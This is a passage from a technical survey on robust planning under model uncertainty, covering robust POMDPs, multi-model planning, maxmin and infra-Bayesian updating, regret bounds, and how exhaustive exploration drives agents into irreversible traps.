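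A delivery drone illustrates the difference. A dented blade gives the drone an unknown but constant chance of drifting, so nature should choose that chance once. The chance of drifting because of wind varies, so nature should be able to choose it again at every step. Some cases fall in between. For example, a city might try out several placements for the monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones and later settle on one, so the chance of detection can change at first but is fixed afterwards.

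Their numerical example has two hidden states, P and Q. The agent first sees one of two equally likely signals. After the first signal the state is P with probability 0.9 and Q with probability 0.1, and after the second it is certainly Q. The agent then has to choose between actions $a$ and $b$ without seeing what happens next:

- From P, the world moves with probability $p$ to a situation where only $a$ pays, and it pays 200. Otherwise only $b$ pays, and it pays 100.
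- From Q, the world moves with probability $q$ to a situation where only $b$ pays, and it pays 200. Otherwise only $a$ pays, and it pays 100.

Nature can set $p$ and $q$ anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The best strategies for both sides are as follows.

| | Nature chooses once | Nature may choose again |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of $a$ after first signal | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent's chance of $a$ after second signal | 7/10 | 2/3 |
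| Nature's $q$ after first signal | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| Nature's $q$ after second signal | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Value to the agent | 66.67 | 65.5 |

With this policy, a low $q$ hurts the agent slightly after the first signal. If $q$ must be the same after both signals, the agent can offset this loss by choosing $a$ slightly more often after the second signal, so that a low $q$ helps it there by the same amount. If nature can choose $q$ after seeing the signal, it sets $q$ low only after the first signal, and the agent loses this offset.

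The gap here is less than 2%, but the order of play can matter much more. In another example, action $a$ yields 300 with probability $p$ and $b$ yields 300 with probability $1-p$, with $p$ again between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature chooses $p$ before seeing the action, the agent can toss a coin to choose between them and guarantee an average of 150. If nature sees the action first, the guarantee drops to 30. A single parameter links the two actions in this example, but Bovy and colleagues also give an example in which each action has its own uncertainty and nature's choices are fixed. The corresponding values there are 51.4 and 40.

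Researchers have not always stated which of these assumptions their algorithms make. Bovy and colleagues classified six published algorithms. Four let nature see the agent's action and choose again at every step, while the other two make nature choose once, before the agent acts. Soroush Saghafian, who developed one of the first four, posed a problem with a single fixed but unknown model but solved it with a method that lets the model change. Two solvers given the same ranges can therefore return different policies, each correct under its own assumptions. Giving nature more freedom never raises the agent's worst-case value, so a guarantee against changing probabilities also holds for fixed ones.

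### Robust value iteration

In 2015 Takayuki Osogami extended value iteration, the standard backward calculation, to robust POMDPs. For an ordinary POMDP, the planner stores a set of vectors $\alpha$, each listing one fixed plan's value in every hidden state. In the bridge example, crossing has the vector (10, −100) and the detour has (2, 2). A plan's value at belief $b$ is the average $\sum_s b(s)\alpha(s)$, and $V(b)$ is the highest of these averages.

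The robust version adds nature's choice to the belief equation:

$$V(b) = \max_a \min_{P} \Big[ \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \max_{\alpha} \sum_{s'} \alpha(s') \sum_s b(s)\,P(s',o \mid s,a) \Big]$$

Here $P$ gives the joint probability of the next state and observation. For each candidate $P$, the planner picks the best stored plan for every observation, and the worst case is the $P$ that makes the total lowest. The total is a sum of maxima of linear functions of $P$, so it is convex. If the uncertainty set consists of intervals, linear programming can find its minimum.

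Osogami proved that the resulting value is again a convex function of the belief, so the planner can still approximate it with vectors. But the planner has to solve an optimisation problem for every belief and action it examines, and Galesloot and colleagues note that this limits the approach to small state spaces.

### Finite-memory controllers and pessimistic iterative planning

A planner can avoid beliefs by giving the agent a finite-state controller, which has a small, fixed set of memory nodes. One table gives the probability of each action for every node and observation, and another gives the next node. A controller with $k$ nodes in a task with $n$ states has at most $nk$ pairs of node and state, so a program can calculate its worst-case value exactly with the robust equation.

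Finding a good controller is harder than evaluating one. An earlier method by Murat Cubuktepe and colleagues requires the designer to fix the controller's number of nodes in advance. Galesloot and colleagues found that allowing more nodes sometimes made this method's results worse, because each extra node adds variables to the optimisation.

Their alternative, pessimistic iterative planning, alternates between improving the controller and finding a model that is bad for it. The version they tested, rFSCNet, works as follows:

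1. Start with any POMDP whose probabilities lie within the ranges. Compute a good policy for it with an ordinary approximate solver, and simulate that policy to record its histories and action probabilities.
2. Train a recurrent neural network to reproduce those action probabilities from the histories, and extract a finite-state controller from the network's internal memory.
3. Calculate the controller's worst-case value over the whole uncertainty set.
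4. Use a linear program to find a POMDP in the set that is as bad as possible for this controller. Return to the first step with that POMDP, and continue training the same network.

With the network, there is no need to choose the memory size in advance. The controller can be evaluated exactly, whereas a neural policy's value can only be estimated by simulation. The program returns the controller with the best worst-case value found in any round.

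Galesloot and colleagues show that the alternation settles at a local optimum if every new controller improves on the last and every new model is a true worst case. The second condition is achievable, but training a neural network does not guarantee the first. In state Q of the previous example, the best action is $a$ when $q$ is 0.1. The worst case for always playing $a$ is $q$ = 0.9, where the best action is $b$. The worst case for always playing $b$ is $q$ = 0.1, so a planner that optimized against only the latest model would switch between the two actions forever. Always playing $a$ guarantees 10 and always playing $b$ guarantees 20, while playing $a$ two-thirds of the time guarantees 66.7. Carrying the network over from round to round may help it reach such a mixture, but does not guarantee it.

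On four benchmark tasks, rFSCNet was more robust than several baselines and competitive with Cubuktepe and colleagues' solver. The baselines included networks trained on one fixed model or on random models from the set, and comparing rFSCNet with these networks tests whether choosing pessimistic models helps.

### Planning for a short list of models

Sometimes the designer has a few complete models instead of a range for each probability. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of experts who disagree about how to protect an endangered bird. The planner looks for a single policy with the highest worst-case value across the models, $\max_\pi \min_i V_i^\pi$, where $V_i^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under model $i$. The model stays fixed once chosen.

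Even a worst-case planner has a reason to investigate if it assumes that the unknown model stays fixed. Suppose one expert blames predators for the bird's decline and another blames disease. The right treatment yields a payoff of 10 and the wrong one yields 2, so choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an average of 6. A season of monitoring reduces the payoff by 1 and identifies the cause 90% of the time, which raises the guarantee to 8.2 under either expert's model. If the cause could change after the monitoring, the result would be useless in the worst case, and monitoring would lower the guarantee to 5. A robust planner that lets the model change at every step can therefore assign no value to learning about a model that is in fact constant.

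Bovy and colleagues treat the correct model as part of the hidden state, as Bayes-adaptive planning does, so that nature chooses only the initial belief over models. The worst-case value is the minimum of the ordinary value function over those beliefs, which is the value a Bayes-optimal agent achieves with the least favourable prior. The planner may have to randomise to guarantee this value, because several plans can be equally good under that prior while only the right mixture protects against every model. A linear program finds the prior, and its dual gives the mixture.

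The AB-HSVI algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value at each belief. It finds the initial belief where the lower bound is lowest, searches forward from there to tighten both bounds, and repeats until the gap at the worst belief is small enough.

The algorithm can still solve only tiny problems. With three states, three actions and three experts, one bird problem took 58 seconds when the experts disagreed only about transitions, 85 seconds when they disagreed only about observations, and 2,039 seconds when they disagreed about both. The algorithm did not converge within the one-hour limit on problems with four or five states. Across seven problem sizes, it finished five of the problems with uncertain observations, two of those with uncertain transitions and one of those with both. The researchers generated these problems at random and kept the harder ones.

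RockSample is a standard test in which a rover has to find out which rocks are worth collecting. In this version, a 3 × 3 grid held two, three or four rocks, only one of them good, and each model treated a different rock as the good one. Solving for all the models together took 2.1 times as long as solving them one by one when there were two models, 17.7 times with three, and 65.1 times with four. The robust policy's guaranteed value was close to what an agent could earn if it knew the model, and far above what it could earn by planning for the wrong one.

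### How much sensor error a policy can tolerate

Robust planning needs ranges for the model's uncertain probabilities, and designers may have no basis for choosing them. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, instead start with a finished policy and the largest loss of value the designer will accept. They then calculate how far the observation probabilities can change before the loss exceeds that limit. They suggest this check for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, whose designers computed its policy with an approximate model of what the aircraft can observe.

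The policy of inspecting the bridge and crossing on a good reading can tolerate a less accurate inspection when fewer bridges are rotten. If 5% of bridges are rotten, the inspection's accuracy could fall from 90% to 48% before the policy became worse than the detour. If 30% are rotten, the accuracy could fall only to 87%.

Kraske and colleagues let every observation probability change by up to $\delta$, provided that possible observations stay possible and impossible ones stay impossible. Increasing $\delta$ only adds models, so it cannot raise the worst-case value. The algorithm can therefore find the limit on $\delta$ by bisection, testing 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on.

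Each test requires a worst-case evaluation, and its difficulty depends on whether the error rates are fixed or can vary with the agent's history. In one example, a rover has to decide whether to cross a sandy corridor. It can cross if the sand is large-grained and smooth, or small-grained and angular. The rover measures grain size first and then texture. Suppose the sand is large-grained and angular, so the rover would get stuck. If it has measured the size correctly, the worst case is that it misreads the texture as smooth and crosses. If it has mistaken the grains for small, the worst case is a correct texture reading, because a second error would send it safely round the long way. The sensor can produce the worst case in both situations only if its error rate depends on the rover's history.

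Allowing history-dependent errors makes the calculation easier, because the worst-case errors can be calculated separately at each memory node of the controller. The running time is then polynomial in the size of the problem, whereas the bound for fixed errors is exponential. The easier calculation never overstates how much fixed error the policy can tolerate, so a designer can use it as a safe estimate. Kraske and colleagues ran their programs on problems with tens of thousands of states, far more than the robust planners above can handle, partly because the programs only evaluate a given policy instead of finding one.

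### Robust POMDPs as games

A robust POMDP is formally equivalent to a game against nature. In 2024 Bovy and colleagues translated robust POMDPs into two-player games in which each player may see only part of the state. They used the translation to prove that an optimal value and policy exist for every finite horizon. They left open whether the game always has an equilibrium when rewards are discounted and there is no final step.

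Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, showed that the translation also works in reverse, for rectangular sets with finitely many corners and probabilities that may change. They turn a robust POMDP into a game by splitting each step in two, so that the agent picks an action and then the opponent picks a corner of the uncertainty set. If the chance of success lies between 0.7 and 0.9, the corners are 0.7 and 0.9, and an opponent that picks each half the time produces 0.8. They turn a game into a robust POMDP by replacing each of the opponent's turns with a state in which the agent has only one action and nature picks the probabilities.

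Both translations preserve the whole distribution of the return, up to a constant factor, so the equivalence holds for CVaR and exponential criteria as well as expected return.

The companion paper *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves the same equivalence for goals such as staying safe or reaching a target. It uses the equivalence to apply known results about the difficulty of solving games to robust POMDPs. In the table below, "exponential" means that the worst-case running time of any correct algorithm grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and "undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer every case correctly.

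| Question about the agent's best policy | Both sides see the state | Only nature sees the state | Neither fully sees the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it avoid the bad states for certain? | Linear time | Exponential | Exponential |
| Can it reach the goal with probability one? | Linear time | Exponential | Open |
| Can it get as close to probability one as required? | Linear time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
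| Can it avoid the bad states with at least a given probability? | No polynomial method known | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The first row explains why the shields in the previous section had to work with so many sets of states. The last row shows that the exact problem is harder when the designer accepts a small chance of failure than when the designer accepts none.

For rewards, much of the difficulty comes from the hidden state rather than the uncertain model. Latha and colleagues derive their hardness results for partial observability from ordinary POMDPs, which are robust POMDPs with one model in the set. With a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can always decide whether the agent can guarantee a given expected return, but the problem is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient method is very unlikely. With undiscounted rewards and no final step, the problem is undecidable.

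The problem is more tractable with discounted rewards. An algorithm can approximate the best value as closely as the designer likes, but no algorithm can always decide whether that value is strictly above a given threshold. A close enough approximation can confirm that the value is above the threshold, but if the two are equal, every approximation leaves open the possibility that the value is slightly higher. The same is true of CVaR, while the answer for the exponential criterion is still unknown.

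## Learning with sets of beliefs

The robust planners described so far take their uncertainty set from the designer and never revise it. A learning agent has to revise its set as evidence comes in, which is harder than updating a single belief. Economists were the first to encounter this problem, when they tried to explain how people bet without knowing the odds.

### Maxmin expected utility

Another of Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments uses an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and a bet pays 1 if it covers the ball's colour. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on black-or-yellow to a bet on red-or-yellow. As with the two boxes of marbles, a set of beliefs can explain both choices although no single belief can.

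Let $x$ be the probability of black, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while a bet on black wins with probability $x$, which may be 0. Black-or-yellow wins with probability 2/3 whatever $x$ is, while red-or-yellow wins with probability $1-x$, which may be as low as 1/3. An agent that judges each bet by its worst case therefore makes both typical choices, preferring red to black and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow.

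*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gave this rule its standard form:

$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\,dP$$

Here $f$ is a bet, $u$ is the utility of its payoffs, and $C$ is a closed, convex set of probability distributions (convex means it contains every weighted average of its members). Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's choices fit this formula exactly when they satisfy a few conditions. One of these, uncertainty aversion, requires that if the person finds two bets equally good, they find a random mixture of the two at least as good as either. In the urn example, a bet on black might have no chance of winning, and neither might a bet on yellow, but tossing a coin to choose between them wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains.

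Ordinary expected utility also requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this requirement only when the third option has a sure payoff, because an uncertain one might hedge one option but not the other. Their theorem derives the set $C$ from a person's choices, so it does not determine which set a designer should give an agent.

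### News that reverses a preference

Suppose the agent has bet on black-or-yellow. Someone who has seen the ball says that it is not yellow, and the agent may now swap its bet for one on red-or-yellow. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately. The probability of black becomes $x/(1/3+x)$, which ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1. The original bet can now win only on black, so it guarantees nothing, while the new one wins on red and guarantees 1/3. The agent therefore swaps, and would pay a fee of almost 1/3 to do so.

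Always swapping is a mistake by the agent's original standard, because it may win only a third of the time, while keeping the bet wins two-thirds of the time whatever is in the urn. An agent that foresaw the swap would pay not to hear the news. The agent departs from its original plan much as a planner does when it restarts its CVaR calculation partway through a run, though here the cause is ambiguity.

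Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use a similar urn to show that changing the updating formula is not enough. Once yellow is ruled out, the choice between winning on black and winning on red is the same whether or not yellow would have paid. But the typical bettor wants red if yellow pays nothing and black if yellow pays, and cannot follow both plans with an updating rule that depends only on what can still happen.

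Their own solution applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, chosen according to the agent's plan. An agent that had bet on black-or-yellow could keep only the distributions in which black is at least as likely as red, and an agent that had bet on red alone could keep only those in which black is no more likely than red. Both agents would then stick to their bets, but they would hold different beliefs after seeing the same evidence. Hill (2020) argues instead that economists use the wrong formal definition of dynamic consistency (the requirement that an agent still wants to follow its plan), and that a better one removes the conflict.

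Updating each distribution separately also ignores how well each one predicted the evidence. The probability of hearing "not yellow" was only 1/3 if the urn has no black balls and 1 if it has no yellow balls, yet both possibilities count equally in the minimum after the update. With a very broad set, this method of updating can prevent learning altogether. If the set includes priors arbitrarily close to certainty that black is rare, then after any finite number of draws some of them will have barely moved, and the worst case will stay where it was.

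### Rectangular sets and their price

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep the principle that only what can still happen matters, and restrict the belief set instead. A set is rectangular if any belief in it about the next piece of news can be combined with any belief in it about what follows. They prove that an agent with maxmin preferences at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. The condition resembles the one of the same name in robust planning, where nature's choice in one state never limits its choice in another.

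The urn's set is not rectangular when the news is whether the ball is yellow. A high chance of yellow means few black balls, so it always comes with a high chance of red if the ball is not yellow. To make the set rectangular, the designer has to add the missing combinations. The chance of yellow can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red if the ball is not yellow anything from 1/3 to 1. Combining the lowest chance of yellow with the highest chance of red gives an urn with only red balls, and the opposite combination gives an urn where one ball in nine is red.

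With this larger set, the agent prefers red-or-yellow from the start, so it never reverses its choice. Red-or-yellow still guarantees 1/3, but black-or-yellow now guarantees nothing, since all the balls might be red. To become consistent, the agent has dropped the one fact it knew for certain, that a third of the balls are red.

Whether this drawback arises depends on the order in which the agent learns things. If the agent first learned whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular, because the chance of red is fixed at 1/3 and the split between black and yellow is unrestricted. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that requiring dynamic consistency may be limiting. They defend it partly because a theory without it needs an added account of how an agent settles conflicts between its earlier and later preferences.

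Recursion, where the agent works out a plan's value backwards one stage at a time, also restricts other models of ambiguity. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that, under a standard monotonicity condition, recursion implies constant absolute ambiguity aversion. Such an agent cannot become more willing to accept ambiguity as its guaranteed payoff rises.

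### Keeping account of the branches that did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed from 2020, keeps the original set and changes the update. Each member of the set is a pair $(\lambda\mu, \beta)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ is a weight, and $\beta$ is an offset. The pair values a return $f$ at $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + \beta$, and the agent plans for the pair that gives the lowest value. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update as

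$$(\lambda\mu,\ \beta) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ \beta + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

where $L$ is 1 for outcomes that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and $g$ is the return under the agent's plan. The first part deletes the outcomes that the observation has ruled out, without scaling up the others. The second part adds to the offset what the agent would have expected to earn in the deleted outcomes.

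In the urn, each distribution starts with a weight of 1 and an offset of 0. If yellow would have paid 1, the news that the ball is not yellow raises the offset to the chance of yellow, $2/3 - x$. A bet on black is then worth $x + (2/3 - x) = 2/3$ under every distribution, while a bet on red is worth $1/3 + (2/3 - x)$, which may be as low as 1/3, so the agent still prefers black. If yellow would have paid nothing, the offset stays at 0 and the agent still prefers red, so the news changes neither of Ellsberg's choices.

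| Guaranteed value of a bet on | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, before the news | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Each distribution updated separately | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rectangular set, before the news | 1/9 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rectangular set, after the news | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Update with offsets | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A final step rescales the values so that a sure payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1. This rescaling shifts and stretches the value of every option equally, so it never changes the agent's choice. If the set contains only one distribution, the whole procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

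The weights also depend on how well each distribution predicted the evidence. A distribution that made the evidence very unlikely keeps little weight on the remaining outcomes. Most of its value is then in the offset, which the agent can no longer influence, so the distribution has little effect on how the agent compares actions.

In return, the agent has to take into account events that it knows did not happen. It keeps its bet on black, even though that bet may now have no chance of winning, because the whole plan was guaranteed to win two-thirds of the time. The agent's state of belief also depends on its rewards and plan, much as the information state for exponential cost depends on the costs.

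### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism had to allow consistent updating, but its main purpose was to analyse reinforcement learning without assuming realizability, as Kosoy explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Realizability means that the true environment is among the models the agent considers, and standard guarantees for Bayesian agents depend on it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) points out that no prior can include every possible environment. An agent in the real world would need a model of everything around it, including people and programs as complex as itself.

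An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the robot's movements and the objects it handles, but they cannot describe the people in the house, who may also change their behaviour in response to what the robot has done. The hypothesis therefore gives a distribution for the objects and a set of distributions for the people, and it is true if the people's behaviour always stays within the set.

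The agent can have many such hypotheses and put ordinary probabilities on them. If hypothesis $i$ has prior weight $w_i$ and set $\Psi_i$, a policy with return $f$ is worth

$$\sum_i w_i \min_{a \in \Psi_i} a(f)$$

The agent assumes the worst within each hypothesis but averages across hypotheses, so it can still choose between policies even if one of its hypotheses is that anything might happen. If every policy has the same terrible worst case under a hypothesis, that hypothesis lowers every policy's average by the same amount and doesn't affect the choice.

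This weakens the realizability assumption. The guarantees still require at least one of the agent's partial descriptions to be true, but a true partial description is much easier to find than a complete one.

### What Appel and Kosoy proved

Appel and Kosoy study an agent that acts for $T$ rounds. A model $M$ assigns each action a convex set of distributions over what the agent may observe. In each round nature picks any distribution from the set for the chosen action, and its pick may depend on everything that has happened before. Let $f^M(a)$ be the lowest expected reward that $M$ allows for action $a$. The agent's regret, its shortfall from a benchmark, is

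$$\max_{\theta \text{ consistent with } M} \Big( T \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \Big)$$

where $\theta$ is the way nature actually behaves. The benchmark is the best reward that the agent could have guaranteed if it had known $M$ from the start. Work on adversarial learning usually compares the agent with the best action in hindsight, but for some robust MDPs the regret on that measure must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

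Several models can be true at once. If an action always gives an average reward of at least 0.6, then "at least 0.3" and "at least 0.6" are both true. An agent with low regret for every model in its class must do nearly as well as the most favourable true model guarantees, so it isn't limited to the weaker guarantee.

The algorithm estimates what each action leads to, then chooses the probability of taking each action to limit regret under models that the agent would find hard to tell apart from the estimate. The measure of similarity is not symmetric. A model that allows any chance of rain between 20% and 60% could have produced data that fit an estimate of 40%, but a model that fixes the chance at 40% could not have produced all the data that the wider range allows.

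The estimates come from a procedure that works like a betting market, where each model is a bettor and the odds are the estimates. A true model makes money whenever the odds stray outside what it allows. The procedure sets the odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit forever, and the total error of the estimates under a true model stays small. The limit on this error grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

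An extra bettor makes money when the market expects too much reward. A learner with sets of beliefs needs this bettor because accurate predictions don't prevent over-optimism the way they do for a learner with a single belief. For example, if a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for an action and the actual reward is 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 never conflicts with the model but could mislead the agent indefinitely.

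Appel and Kosoy apply the method to robust MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, where the agent has to learn the uncertainty set from experience. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret after $T$ episodes is at most of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$, so halving the average regret per episode now takes four times as many episodes instead of eight. For robust linear bandits, which have no state, they reduce the bound's dependence on the number of dimensions from quadratic to linear.

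They also give a lower bound on regret for any algorithm. A gap remains between the upper and lower bounds. In one case, the upper bound grows as $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound as $T^{1/2}$. Together, the bounds still show which problems an agent can learn with regret that grows as a power of $T$ with exponent below one, if a good enough estimator exists.

The robust MDP algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. In that application, the agent also sees the state. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a critical essay, reports Kosoy's proof of a more general result that covers hidden states. An agent can learn any class of finite robust POMDPs in which it can always get from any state to any other, whatever nature does. This condition excludes traps. Michael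 Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent is meant for worlds with traps, but it assumes that the true environment is among its models.

### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent. The full set of pairs is infinite, but only its corners can give the lowest value. The update never creates new corners, so the program stores and updates a short list of them. With a single pair in the set, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

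All experiments use stateless problems. The main tests are bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms and its choice does not affect later rounds. In the first test, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process may change these probabilities at every step. The agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4, and it would not switch even if the first arm kept paying more.

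That choice loses at most 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, while always picking the first arm could lose 0.5. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one corner of the range, and some of them picked the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm, so the test mainly shows the harm of a badly chosen prior.

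In the second bandit, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm is also a trap, with a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported figures imply that this chance is 1% per pull and that each run lasts 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is which, but not to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign probabilities to both. One kind of Bayesian agent greedily takes the action that looks best, while the other uses Thompson sampling, which draws a model from the agent's belief and acts as if it were true. Regret here is the shortfall in reward relative to the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

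| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior chance of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
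| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one that expected safe worlds and mostly met risky ones. The misinformed agent recovered slowly because the only strong evidence of a trap is the catastrophe. But its prior had to be very wrong for it to do this badly. Once an agent knows which arm gives more reward, the trapped arm is worth avoiding if the chance of a risky world is above about 4%, so a Bayesian agent that put that chance at 10% would also have been careful.

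In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had about 100 times the median regret of the greedy Bayesian agent. It learned which arm gave the higher reward but avoided it in case that arm was trapped, so it never gathered the evidence that the world was safe. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of pulls, which Aryal and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

This is consistent with Appel and Kosoy's theorem. Their agent would treat "safe" and "risky" as separate models and would have to approach the best guarantee under whichever was true, so in a safe world it would eventually have to use the better arm. Aryal and colleagues' agent puts both worlds into one set and accepts what it can guarantee in the worse one. How much an agent learns depends on which uncertainties the designer puts within a single hypothesis and which the designer splits into separate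 hypotheses.

The trap experiment does not test the main claim for infra-Bayesianism, because the true world was always among the models that both kinds of agent considered. None of the experiments include a hidden state that changes as the agent acts, so the method is still untested in a POMDP. Aryal and colleagues name multi-step problems as future work.

### Foolish policies that meet the guarantee

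The critical essay accepts the theorems but calls the general guarantees "pretty weak". Low regret under every hypothesis does not ensure sensible behaviour in an environment that none of the hypotheses describes well. Suppose each bad observation adds 1 to the agent's loss and each use of a certain useless action adds 0.1, whatever else happens. The agent's policy is to take the useless action as long as good and bad observations strictly alternate, and to stop permanently once the pattern breaks.

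A Bayesian agent whose models all treat rounds as independent can have this policy and still have low regret, because each model makes a long alternating sequence very unlikely. If the real world does alternate, the agent needlessly loses 0.1 on every turn. Allowing for a hostile nature does not rule out the policy either, because a nature that could make the observations alternate could also make them all bad. The agent would then lose 1 per turn, compared with only 0.6 from alternating observations and the useless action together. The worst case never triggers the useless action, so that action does not count against the policy.

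Partial hypotheses do rule out some of these policies. In another of the essay's examples, observations are bad except at positions divisible by a square such as 4, 9 or 25. No POMDP with finitely many states produces this sequence. But an infra-Bayesian agent may have the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth observation is good and nature chooses the rest. Under that hypothesis, nature can make at most two-thirds of the observations bad, for a loss of 0.67 per turn. If the agent took the useless action whenever it saw this sequence, nature could produce the sequence and the agent would lose 0.71 per turn. That policy would have noticeable regret, so an agent with low regret cannot follow it.

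The hypotheses therefore have to account for most of the good things that happen. The essay imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns. If its day goes much better than any of its hypotheses can explain, it can touch the stove and still earn more than its guarantee. Adding hypotheses that limit how bad the rest of the world can be does not easily solve this, because the designer has to choose a period over which to average, and any fixed period will fail in some environments.

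Kosoy replied that a learning agent sometimes has to retry an action that looks bad, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish. The essay's author answered that this agent had already burned its hand many times, and that unrelated good luck should not remove the protection. Kosoy granted that the regret limit does not forbid touching the stove, but argued that a natural learning algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis favored it. Kosoy also proposed a stricter requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that is optimal under the true hypothesis and stays optimal when a little noise is added, but then withdrew it because two hypotheses can both be true without sharing an optimal policy.

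They also disagree about whether any class of hypotheses is both rich enough to cover the real world and small enough for an agent to compute with. The essay's author doubts that theory can settle this. Kosoy considers it natural to assume that such a class exists, and cites the success of deep learning as evidence that simple algorithms can work across many domains. That evidence is indirect, since deep learning systems do not generally use sets of beliefs or plan for the worst case within them.

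## Avoiding irreversible mistakes by pessimism and asking for help

Most reinforcement learning theory, like Kosoy's theorem on robust POMDPs, excludes traps, which are states from which an agent can never recover lost value. It usually assumes that the agent can make up for any mistake later, or that someone resets it after each run. Neither assumption holds for a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards.

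### How thorough exploration leads to destruction

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) showed in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* how dangerous exploration becomes when traps exist. They studied agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every environment a computer could simulate, the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This standard is so lenient that an agent in a trap meets it, because no policy could do better from there.

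An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a button 50 times and lost reward each time. In some computable environment, the first 50 presses have the same results and the 51st brings the highest possible reward forever. The agent's observations so far fit both that environment and the real one, so an agent that is optimal in both has to press the button again. The same argument applies to the 52nd press, and to any plan with a fixed number of steps. If some plan has at least a chance $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time, the agent survives $n$ attempts with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

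The agent therefore either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, with probability one. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because in the real world a person can do fatal harm with even a pen. The proof assumes that the agent never reaches a position where it earns nearly maximal reward forever, because it could then safely stop searching.

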